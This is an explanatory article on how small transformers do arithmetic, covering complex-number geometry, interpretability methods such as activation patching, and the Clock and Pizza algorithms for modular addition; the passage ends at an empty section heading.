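# How transformer language models calculate with numbers, and whether they use the geometry of the complex plane

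## Complex numbers, and the tools for looking inside a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models, which take in text and compute how likely each possible next word or fragment is. A model learns whatever procedure it has for working out 36+59 during training, while an optimiser adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights. Because engineers do not write the rules of arithmetic into the network, anyone who wants to know the procedure has to reconstruct it afterwards. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared it to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read.

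Some of the clearest results in the field concern numbers. Researchers have found networks that represent numbers as points on circles, and a few in which adding two numbers amounts to combining two rotations. Multiplying by a complex number of length one is also a rotation. This raises the question of whether transformers calculate in the complex plane, and in particular whether a language model does so when the prompt poses a problem about complex numbers.

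### Points, lengths and angles

No real number has the square −1, so mathematicians add a new number, i, with i² = −1, and keep the usual rules of algebra. A complex number has the form a+bi, where a and b are real numbers called its real part and imaginary part. Adding i is enough to make every polynomial factor completely (Stanford University, *A Short Note on Complex Numbers*, 2026).

A complex number a+bi, where a and b are real, can be drawn as a point in the complex plane with horizontal coordinate a and vertical coordinate b. Describing the point by these coordinates is called the rectangular form. The polar form instead uses the point's distance from zero, called the modulus, r = √(a²+b²), and its angle θ counterclockwise from the positive horizontal axis, called the argument. It is written r(cos θ + i sin θ), or re^{iθ} for short. For example, 3+2i has modulus √13, about 3.61, and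 argument 33.7°. The number 1−4i has modulus √17, about 4.12, and argument −76.0°, which is negative because the point lies below the axis. The tangent of the argument is b/a, but finding the argument also requires the signs of a and b, because numbers such as 1+i and −1−i have the same ratio and point in opposite directions.

Rectangular form suits addition, where one simply adds the coordinates: (3+2i)+(1−4i) = 4−2i. Multiplication works in either form. In rectangular form the general rule is

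$$(a+bi)(c+di) = (ac-bd) + (ad+bc)i,$$

where the minus sign comes from i² = −1. For (3+2i)(1−4i) the four products are 3·1 = 3, 2·(−4) = −8, 3·(−4) = −12 and 2·1 = 2. Two sums finish the job: 3−(−8) = 11 for the real part and −12+2 = −10 for the imaginary part. The answer is 11−10i.

In polar form one multiplies the moduli and adds the arguments. Here √13 times √17 is √221, about 14.87, and 33.7° plus −76.0° is −42.3°. The point 11−10i is exactly there, since 11²+10² = 221 and the angle whose tangent is −10/11 is −42.3°. The two methods have to agree because of the angle-sum identities of school trigonometry:

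$$\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2-\sin\theta_1\sin\theta_2=\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2),\qquad \cos\theta_1\sin\theta_2+\sin\theta_1\cos\theta_2=\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

The left-hand sides are the rectangular rule for two points on the circle of radius one, and the right-hand sides are the polar rule.

For this problem, the polar rule takes more work, although it is shorter to state. Someone working on paper starts from "3+2i" and wants whole numbers in the answer, but the polar route converts to √13 and 33.7° and then has to convert back without a rounding error. A language model also starts from these characters and has to produce the same kind, so there is some reason to expect, before any experiment, that it would not use angles for a single product of small whole numbers. The polar rule is better suited to high powers, because raising a number to the nth power multiplies its argument by n and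 raises its modulus to the nth power, with no long expansion.

Now hold 3+2i fixed and let the other factor vary. Every point of the plane turns through 33.7° and moves √13 times as far from zero. A rotation with a scaling is a linear map, so a 2×2 matrix can represent it. University of Waterloo's *Complex Multiplication as a Matrix Mapping* derives the matrix by asking where the points (1,0) and (0,1) go: multiplication by a+bi sends them to (a,b) and (−b,a), and these become the columns. For the running example,

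$$\begin{bmatrix}3 & -2\\ 2 & 3\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1\\ -4\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}11\\ -10\end{bmatrix}.$$

Lecture notes from Michigan State University (2005) explain that the matrices of this pattern form a complete copy of the complex numbers. Adding or multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the sum or product of the two complex numbers. Neural network weights are nearly always real, but four real weights in this pattern can multiply by a complex number without i appearing anywhere in the program's code.

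But a fixed matrix can multiply only by a *fixed* complex number. When both factors come from the prompt, the multiplication rule contains ac, bd, ad and bc. These are products of one input with another, so no fixed matrix can produce them from a, b, c and d. A network that multiplies two varying complex numbers therefore needs a nonlinear step, and much of the research on arithmetic in transformers is about where that step happens and what it computes.

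The conjugate of a+bi is a−bi, its mirror image across the horizontal axis. Conjugation keeps the modulus and reverses the sign of the argument, so multiplying by the conjugate of a point on the unit circle (the circle of radius one around zero) undoes the rotation produced by multiplying by the point itself. A number times its conjugate is the square of its modulus, which is always real. For example, (3+2i)(3−2i) = 13. To divide complex numbers, one multiplies the numerator and denominator by the conjugate of the denominator, which makes the denominator real.

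UC Irvine's *A Brief Review of Complex Number Notation* describes the unit circle as the set of rotations about the origin, since multiplying by a number of modulus one changes only the angle. The nth roots of unity, the numbers whose nth power is 1, are n equally spaced points on that circle, starting at 1. For n = 12 they are 30° apart, like the hours on a clock. If they are numbered from 0, root 8 is at 240° and root 6 is at 180°. Their product is at 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, so it is root 2. Likewise, 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12 in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. Adding remainders modulo n is therefore equivalent to multiplying nth roots of unity, and the Clock algorithm, which researchers found in a small trained transformer, depends on this equivalence.

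### From prompt to answer

A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or groups of digits. A learned table gives each token a vector called an embedding. The simplest designs add a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues stress that the stream does no processing of its own. It holds the running sum, and everything one layer passes to another goes through it. Its width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

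Each layer usually has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, and it is the only part that moves information from one position to another. A head computes three vectors from the stream at each position: a query q, a key k and a value v. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. A softmax (raise e to each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

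$$\mathrm{Attn}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}},$$

with d the length of the query vectors. The sum runs only over the current position and earlier ones. The other part is the MLP layer, a small two-layer network of neurons which, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes in its review of the architecture, processes every position independently. After the last layer a final matrix converts the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Both parts of a layer are nonlinear. Attention weights depend on the input and multiply value vectors that also depend on the input, and each MLP neuron passes its sum through a curved or kinked function. Either could in principle supply the products that complex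 multiplication needs.

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, shrank all this until it fitted on a page. Their network has one layer, one head and a residual stream of only two dimensions, so that every internal state is a point one can plot. It sees sequences of the numbers 0 to 10 and plus signs, and after each plus sign it has to output the most recent even number: 8, after 5 3 8 7 +. With x for the token embedding and p for the position embedding, the whole calculation at position i is

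$$e_i=x_i+p_i,\quad z_i=e_i+\mathrm{Attn}_i,\quad h_i=z_i+\mathrm{MLP}(z_i),\quad P=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_i+b).$$

Over 20,000 training steps, the error rate after plus signs fell from about 90%, the rate expected from guessing, to nearly zero. In the trained network, the embeddings of the six even numbers are well apart from one another, those of the five odd numbers are close together, and that of the plus sign is far from both groups. This suits the task, which depends on which even number came last but not on which odd number did. The position embeddings are arranged in order of position, so a head can favour recent tokens. The plus sign's queries lie close to the keys of even numbers, and the value vector of the latest even number moves the plus sign's point into the region of the plane where the final layer outputs that number. Mahajne and Moldwin argue that learned geometry of this kind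 implies an algorithm, which one can check by eye in their toy model.

If a model of ordinary size keeps numbers on a circle, one can't see the circle just by looking at the residual stream, partly because the stream has so many dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also observe that the stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate the entire stream, rotate every matrix that connects to it to match, and get the same outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect the circle to line up with coordinates 1 and 2, or with any other pair, so researchers have to search for the plane it lies in.

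### Finding a circle, and testing whether it matters

The usual way to search is a Fourier transform of the embeddings. A researcher lists the embeddings of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on in order, treats each coordinate as a signal that varies with the number, and measures how much of the signal consists of waves of each period. If the embeddings of 0 to 99 give a strong peak at period 10, for example, then some part of the representation repeats every ten numbers and tracks the last digit. A pair of directions that hold the cosine and sine of a number n at period T,

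$$\cos(2\pi n/T)\quad\text{and}\quad\sin(2\pi n/T),$$

is a Fourier feature, and it places n on a circle at the angle 360°·n/T. At period 10 the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share the point at 252°.

These pairs are also the coordinates of roots of unity, but that alone doesn't show that the model has discovered complex numbers. According to Stanford University's note, any real oscillation is a sum of complex exponentials. For example, cos θ is half of e^{iθ}+e^{−iθ}. A Fourier transform also describes the tides or a violin string in complex numbers. Evidence that later layers *combine* the points by rotation would support the claim about the model.

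A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read some quantity out of activations, the numerical values inside a network while it runs. The linear probe in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) multiplies the activation by one learned weight vector and converts the result into a probability. For arithmetic, researchers could train a probe to tell from the residual stream at the equals sign whether the sum will be odd or even. Success on unseen sums would show that the information is present, but not whether any later layer uses it.

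Testing whether a model uses a component requires intervening in its computation. Ablation removes the component's contribution and measures the effect on performance. For example, a researcher might ablate one attention head during a thousand additions and count the new mistakes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists projects that replace activations with zeros and others that use the component's average over a dataset. It also reports the objection that both methods take the model too far from any state it could actually reach. A wrong answer may then be due more to the unusual state than to the missing information.

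Activation patching avoids this by using activations the model itself produced. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey, treats it as the main causal technique in the field.

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as 12+7= and 12+5=, and save the activations. They then run the model again on one of the prompts, replacing a chosen activation with its value from the other. If copying a single vector from the first prompt into a run on the second changes the answer from 17 to 19, that vector carries the information that distinguishes the two sums. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites uses of this method ranging from factual recall to multiple-choice questions.

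Activation patching can give different results for the same component depending on the direction of copying. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses "denoising" for copying activations from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one, and "noising" for copying them the other way. Denoising identifies activations that are sufficient to restore the right answer, and noising identifies those that are necessary to keep it. Suppose two heads carry the same digit and either one is enough to produce the right answer. Restoring one head repairs the answer, but corrupting one leaves it unchanged, so a researcher who ran only the noising experiment would conclude that neither head mattered.

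An interchange intervention is patching that tests a more specific hypothesis. The researcher picks the part of the activations that supposedly holds one variable, predicts the output for a different value of that variable, and then swaps in that value from a run on another input. For example, when a model adds 34 and 25, a plane in its residual stream might supposedly hold the last digit of the first number. The researcher replaces the contents of that plane with those from a run that began with 58. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now calculate 38+25 and output 63. An output of 83 would mean that the plane held the whole number, and an unchanged output of 59 would mean that it held nothing the model used for the sum. The model is unlikely to output 63 by accident, so a correct prediction is stronger evidence than a good probe score.

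### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that a neural network "uses complex numbers" may mean that its designers built them in. *Comprehensive Survey of Complex-Valued Neural Networks* (Hammad, 2024) reviews networks whose inputs and weights are complex, with applications in radar, sonar, speech enhancement and other fields where the data are waves with an amplitude and a phase. One advantage of these networks is that a single complex-valued neuron can solve the XOR problem (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), which a single real-valued neuron cannot. However, they are slower to train and harder to debug, and most software libraries favour real numbers. Ordinary language models are real-valued, although many contain rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. Designers included this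 rotation to encode position, and it has no bearing on how the model represents a number such as 3.

A different claim is that a network with real weights has learned internal operations that behave like complex arithmetic while it does another task, such as adding remainders. The 2×2 matrices above show that this is possible. To show that a particular network does this, researchers need to find the circle, then show by intervention that the network composes rotations on it and that the output depends on the result.

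The title question depends mainly on whether a language model given the prompt (3+2i)(1−4i) represents the two factors as points in the complex plane and uses their moduli and arguments to compute the product. A correct answer is no evidence that it does, because the model could also get 11−10i from four ordinary products and two sums, using whatever machinery it has for real numbers. Even if its activations contain a circle, the angle on that circle might not represent the argument. For example, a Fourier feature of period 10 puts the real part, 3, at an angle of 108°, which is unrelated to the argument of 3+2i, 33.7°.

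Existing experiments on arithmetic in transformers provide direct evidence about whether models learn operations resembling complex arithmetic for tasks other than a+bi problems. They don't test complex numbers built into a model's design. They provide only indirect evidence about how models solve a+bi problems, by showing which parts a model might have available. No circuit-level study of a+bi problems seems to exist.

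## Addition modulo a prime: a transformer that multiplies points on the unit circle

The best-documented case of a network learning something like complex multiplication is a very small transformer that calculates a+b modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it and worked out its method from its weights. The network represents each number as a point on each of several circles. To add two numbers, it combines their points on each circle using the same products and sums as complex multiplication.

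### A transformer with one task

The prompt has three tokens: the numbers a and b and an equals sign. At the equals sign, the network outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible answer from 0 to 112. The network has one layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and its residual stream has 128 dimensions. Each neuron applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Every number from 0 to 112 is a separate token with its own embedding, which starts out random. Nothing in the input indicates that 58 comes after 57, so the network can only learn the order of the numbers from the sums it trains on.

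Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113×113 = 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it helps to lower the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. It is zero when that probability is 1, and 4.73 when the network spreads its probability evenly over the 113 answers.

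The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. In a replication, 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, accuracy passed 99% on the 3,830 training pairs at epoch 136 but didn't pass 90% on unseen pairs until epoch 10,017. Memorizing the answers to 3,830 sums doesn't provide the answers to the other 8,939, so by then the network must have had some way to calculate them.

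### The Clock algorithm as complex multiplication

Nanda and colleagues named the network's procedure Fourier multiplication. Later work calls it the Clock algorithm, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes. The network runs this procedure in parallel at a handful of frequencies. Each frequency is a whole number k from 1 to 56 that sets the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle, w = 2πk/113.

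The embedding table turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa) and b into cos(wb), sin(wb), which are Fourier features with period 113/k. This is easy for a transformer because the table has a separate entry for each number, so it can store any function of a without the network having to calculate a cosine.

The attention and MLP layers then multiply the entries for a by the entries for b and combine the products:

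$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

That gives the point for a+b. To score a candidate answer c, the output weights compare this point with the point for c:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos wc+\sin(w(a+b))\sin wc.$$

For any given c, cos wc and sin wc are constants, so a fixed matrix can do this step. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a+b or differs from it by 113, so the network has no separate step for subtracting 113 when a sum is too large. The network then adds the scores from all its frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is the answer.

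Now write z_a for the complex number cos wa + i sin wa, which is a 113th root of unity. Multiplying two such numbers gives

$$z_az_b=(\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb)+i(\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb)=z_{a+b}.$$

The real part is the identity for the cosine, and the imaginary part is the identity for the sine. The scoring step is also complex multiplication. Multiplying by the conjugate of z_c turns the point back through the angle of c, and the real part of the result is the score:

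$$\mathrm{Re}(z_az_b\overline{z_c})=\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The network has only real weights, but it represents the real and imaginary parts of the product in separate directions of its activations and calculates both by the rule for multiplying complex numbers. The same arithmetic can be described as multiplying roots of unity or as applying trigonometric identities.

For 8+6 modulo 12, the angles 240° and 180° add up to 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the position of 2. The network works with coordinates instead and never computes 14. With k = 1, the number 8 is at (−0.5, −0.866) and 6 is at (−1, 0). The real part of their product is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5, and the imaginary part is (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866. The point (0.5, 0.866) is at 60°. The network then compares this point with all twelve candidates. Candidate 2 gets a score of 1, candidates 1 and 3 get 0.866, and candidates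 0 and 4 get 0.5. The scores continue to fall with distance, reaching −1 for candidate 8 on the opposite side of the circle.

### Why one circle is not enough

In this example the right answer scores only 0.134 higher than its neighbours. With 113 numbers on the circle and k = 1, the gap shrinks to about 0.0015. A network could still pick the right answer, but the softmax turns differences between scores into probabilities, so a confident answer would need very large weights, which weight decay discourages.

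A second frequency helps because different wrong answers score highest at it. On the 12-hour clock, k = 5 places neighbouring numbers 150° apart, so the right answer's neighbours score −0.866 at that frequency. When the scores from both frequencies are added, the right answer gets 2, its neighbours get 0, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, two hours away, get 1.

Nanda and colleagues' network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, neighbouring numbers are about 45° apart and eight steps come to 357°, almost a full circle, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these two frequencies, but well below zero at frequency 52. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would total 5, an answer wrong by 8 about 1.4, and an answer wrong by 16 about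 2.6.

Because 113 is prime, all 113 numbers land on different points whatever k is, so any frequency is usable. If the modulus were 12, k = 2 would put 2 and 8 on the same point.

### Where the products come from

A lookup table can supply the cosines and a fixed matrix can compute the scores, but calculating the products in between requires a nonlinear step. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda's earlier write-up of the project, reports that both the attention and MLP parts of the layer compute these products.

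In attention, a head multiplies the value vector for a by the weight it gives to a. Nanda and colleagues found that this weight is close to

$$0.5+\alpha(\cos wa-\cos wb)+\beta(\sin wa-\sin wb),$$

with one frequency per head. The formula accounts for 98% to 99% of the variation in each of the four heads. In two heads the value vectors carry mainly the same frequency as the weights (35 in one head, 52 in the other), so the head's output contains products of cosines and sines. The other two heads have opposite patterns, so their weights add up to nearly one whatever the input. Together they mostly pass on a larger copy of the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and the network uses these heads to make up for it.

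The MLP neurons do the rest. Neuron 0, for instance, works at frequency 42. According to Nanda's write-up, the product terms in its activation are roughly

$$36(\cos wa\sin wb+\sin wa\cos wb)-10\cos wa\cos wb+38\sin wa\sin wb,$$

and it also has a constant and some terms in a or b alone. The bracket is sin(w(a+b)). A little algebra turns the remaining two terms into −24cos(w(a+b)) + 14cos(w(a−b)). The neuron therefore contains both coordinates of the product, mixed with a quantity that depends on the *difference* of the inputs and is useless for a sum. No single neuron performs the complex multiplication. The output matrix adds up many neurons of the same frequency in proportions that make the unwanted terms cancel.

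Nanda and colleagues did not explain how a layer of ReLUs produces such terms. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, call the MLP the last black box in these models. They show that in a related network with constant attention, the MLP's sum over neurons approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle under the curve.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give a similar account of a network with no attention at all, in which 512 neurons add modulo 23. Each neuron settles on one frequency and has a phase φ, an offset that determines where on the circle it responds most. The easiest case to follow is a neuron that squares its input, which He and colleagues use for much of their theory. Squaring cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) produces, among other terms,

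$$2\cos(wa+\phi)\cos(wb+\phi)=\cos(w(a+b)+2\phi)+\cos(w(a-b)).$$

He and colleagues found that the phase of each neuron's output weights is twice the phase of its input weights. The output weights therefore match the phase of the term in a+b. The term in a−b is the same for every neuron, but the output weights that multiply it have different phases, so its contributions cancel when those phases are evenly spread. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among noisy neurons.

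### Testing the explanation

The embeddings in Nanda and colleagues' network have appreciable strength at only six of the 56 frequencies, and later parts of the network make significant use of only five of those six. If the network had stored its answers in an arbitrary table, its embeddings would have some strength at all 56. The matrix from neurons to logits is even more concentrated on a few frequencies. Subtracting the cosine and sine waves of the five key frequencies leaves less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

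This makes a memorised table very unlikely, but it does not show how the network combines two points. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that have circles like these and average the two points instead of multiplying them. To find out what is computed from a and b in their own network, Nanda and colleagues took the directions that the output matrix reads as cosines and sines and measured how the MLP's activity along each of them depends on the inputs:

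| Frequency | Cosine direction: cos·cos, sin·sin | Sine direction: sin·cos, cos·sin |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6, −43.6 | 44.1, 44.1 |
| 35 | 40.7, −43.6 | 41.8, 41.8 |
| 41 | 44.8, −44.8 | 44.5, 44.5 |
| 42 | 64.6, −68.5 | 67.8, 67.8 |
| 52 | 60.5, −65.5 | 64.5, 64.5 |

Complex multiplication requires the two numbers in the middle column to be equal in size but opposite in sign, and the two in the right-hand column to be equal. If the two numbers in the middle column had the same sign, the network would be calculating the cosine of a−b. A single multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance along each direction. This is the paper's most direct evidence on whether the network multiplies complex numbers.

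The logits also fit this account. There are about 1.44 million of them, one for each combination of a, b and c, and a sum of five cosine waves with five fitted coefficients explains 95% of their variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this sum, the test loss fell from 2.4×10⁻⁷ to 4.7×10⁻⁸, so most of the remaining 5% is noise that slightly worsens the network's predictions.

They made similar replacements earlier in the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 have more than 85% of their variance explained by products and single terms at one frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the fitted formula raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Keeping only the parts of each neuron's activation that depend on a+b lowered the loss by 77%. These substitutions show that later steps can work from the sums of waves alone, which a good fit by itself would not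 show.

The ablations test whether the network has some other way to get its answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also deleted the ten cosine and sine directions from the MLP's output. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer equal probability. If the network had also kept memorised answers, it should still have got at least the training pairs right. The usual objection to ablation is that an unusual internal state can itself cause errors. That might explain the deletions that raised the loss, but it cannot explain why the network does better when only the five frequencies remain.

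The method also recurs when the details change. Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights each had three or four key frequencies, which mostly differed from network to network. Removing these frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Nanda and colleagues also found variants of the algorithm in two-layer transformers and with the moduli 53 and 109. The cosine waves fit some of these networks less closely. When they regularised networks by randomly switching off 20% of the neurons during training instead of using weight decay, the embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies, and the cosine waves explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in the logits.

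Even networks with the same starting weights can learn different frequencies. In its replication, 575-lab trained a network for the modulus 113 twice with identical settings, data and random seed, and got five frequencies in one run and four in the other. It attributes the difference to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor. The circles are also easy to miss. People usually plot high-dimensional data along the two directions in which the data vary most. For the four-frequency network, this plot shows a shapeless blob, because it has only two dimensions for four circles of similar size. When 575-lab projected the same embeddings onto the plane of one frequency at a time, all four circles appeared.

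### What happens before the jump in accuracy

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could search checkpoints saved during training for signs of the algorithm before it improved the test results. They used two measurements. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the Clock improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the *training* pairs with those frequencies removed, so it is low as long as the network has memorized their answers.

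For the first 1,400 epochs the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, as one would expect from memorisation. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the training loss stayed low and the test loss stayed high, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose. The rise in excluded loss means that the network relied more and more on its circles, even for pairs it had memorised. From 9,400 to 14,000 the total size of the weights and the test loss both dropped sharply. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay was then removing the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), summarising the work, explains that noise from memorisation had been drowning out an algorithm that was already there.

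So the network did not suddenly learn the Clock around epoch 10,000. 575-lab's checkpoints suggest that the embeddings still became much cleaner near the jump. One of their four circles was clean by epoch 4,100, and the other three became clean between epochs 8,400 and 10,300.

The delay depends on the training conditions. When trained on 60% or more of the pairs, Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised immediately, using the same algorithm. With only 10% or 20% of the pairs, they did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. Without weight decay or another suitable form of regularisation, the networks memorised their training pairs but never generalised.

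### How far this is from a+bi

The network has one layer and performs one task, with a vocabulary of 113 numbers and an equals sign. *A Toy Model of Universality* points out that the Fourier method is specific to modular addition. Ordinary addition does not wrap round, and researchers had to run separate experiments to look for the Clock in pretrained language models. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks.

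The experiment is also limited as evidence about complex arithmetic. All the points on the circles have modulus one, so the network never has to multiply two lengths. Its training data contain only remainders, so the angles are not the arguments of any complex numbers in the prompt. The experiment does show that gradient training can produce the complex multiplication rule in a transformer with real weights, on a task where the rule is useful.

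In a later review of his write-up, Nanda says that people tend to overrate the specific algorithm. He thinks the work was valuable mainly because it showed that one can reverse-engineer a trained network at all, and he concedes that some details remained unexplained even in this network.

Researchers have since come closer to complete explanations of small models, partly by choosing models that are easier to explain. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The prompt assigns values to variables, and the model must output the sum of two of them modulo n. Attention looks up the values and passes them to an MLP, which adds them, so the analysis has to cover retrieval as well as arithmetic.

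Mahajne and Moldwin studied an even simpler model, a two-dimensional transformer that outputs the latest even number after a plus sign. Its 12 tokens and 8 positions give only 96 possible input points, and they plotted all of them at every stage. They also followed the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + through the whole network to its answer, 6. As with grokking, the error rate lagged behind the loss, hardly moving for the first 7,500 training steps while the loss was already falling.

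Mahajne and Moldwin claim near-complete interpretability only for the embeddings and the attention, and only for one trained network. They treat the MLP and the output layer as a map from points to answers. They can draw the whole map because it is two-dimensional, but they do not explain how the neurons produce it. Their task also involves no arithmetic. A two-dimensional residual stream has room for only one circle, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network uses ten directions to hold five circles.

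## The same circle with a different calculation: the Clock and the Pizza

Networks that store numbers on the same kind of circle can add them in different ways. Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza* with two small transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. In the other, they fixed every attention weight at the same constant, so the attention layer could only add what it read from a and b. This removes one way of multiplying, because the weights no longer depend on the input. Both networks learned to add and placed the 59 numbers on near-perfect circles, but only the one with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock.

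### Adding the points instead of multiplying them

The network with constant attention takes the average of the points for a and b. Zhong and colleagues call its method the Pizza algorithm. Write z_a for the point at angle wa, as before. Taking out a factor of e^{iw(a+b)/2} leaves half of e^{iθ}+e^{−iθ} with θ = w(a−b)/2, which is cos θ, so

$$\frac{z_a+z_b}{2}=\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)e^{iw(a+b)/2}.$$

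The direction of the average depends on the sum a+b, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference a−b.

In the earlier example of 8+6 modulo 12, the numbers are 30° apart, so 8 is at (−0.5, −0.866) and 6 is at (−1, 0). Their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.433), which is 0.866 from the centre at an angle of 210°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, the position of 2. The sum 3+11 is also 2 modulo 12, but its midpoint is at 30°, on the opposite side of the centre, because the cosine in the formula is negative for this pair. Doubling 30° also gives 60°. All pairs with the same sum modulo 12 have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to identify that line. The points closest to each line form two opposite wedges, like slices of a pizza.

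Squaring the midpoint would double its angle, but a ReLU layer cannot square a number exactly. It can take an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and absolute values are nearly good enough, because |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t for every angle t. If the midpoint is x+iy, then

$$|x|-|y|\approx\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b)),$$
$$\frac{|x+y|-|x-y|}{\sqrt2}\approx\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\sin(w(a+b)).$$

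For 8+6 the left-hand sides are 0.317 and 0.612, which is a point at 62.6°. The nearest hour is at 60°, so the answer is still 2. Comparing this point with each candidate c, as the Clock does, gives the score

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Trained networks use more absolute-value terms than this. In a related network with no attention layer, Zhong and colleagues traced one circle through 44 neurons. The combined output of these neurons closely follows a cosine of twice the midpoint's angle.

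Apart from the approximation, the Pizza's output is the complex product z_a z_b multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. It has the right direction, even though no step multiplies one input by the other, only because both points have the same modulus. For 3+2i and 1−4i, which have different moduli, the sum 4−2i has argument −26.6°. Doubling that gives −53.1°, but their product has argument −42.3°. A model could not use the Pizza to multiply complex numbers with different moduli unless it rescaled them first.

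### What happens to opposite points

If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. On the 12-hour clock this happens with 1+7, 2+8 and 3+9, so the Pizza cannot distinguish their sums. With 59 numbers, no two points are exactly opposite, but the midpoints of the most nearly opposite pairs are only 0.027 from the centre, so a little noise is enough to hide their direction.

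Circles at other frequencies help, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues deleted all but one circle from the embeddings, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a−b. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4% in one test and 99.7% in another, and with all six it was 100%. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to reach 100%, and with just one, its accuracy did not depend on a−b.

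Three of the six circles in the Pizza network seem to have formed to cover for the other three. Each has twice the spacing of its partner, so it holds the points z_a² and z_b², and their midpoint is

$$\frac{z_a^2+z_b^2}{2}=\cos(w(a-b))\,z_az_b.$$

This already has the full angle w(a+b), so the network does not have to double the angle. When a and b are opposite on the partner circle, the cosine is −1, and the output weights reverse the sign. For 1+7, both numbers are at 60° on the circle with doubled spacing, so their midpoint is too. The opposite direction, 240°, is the position of 8 on the original clock.

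These extra circles get only 16.7% of sums right by themselves, and the finished network hardly needs them, since the 99.7% above is its accuracy without them. They mattered more in a network that Zhong and colleagues examined after 600 epochs, where removing one circle lowered the accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. The researchers guess that the extra circles form early to cover the weak spots and that weight decay later makes them less important.

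### Telling the two apart

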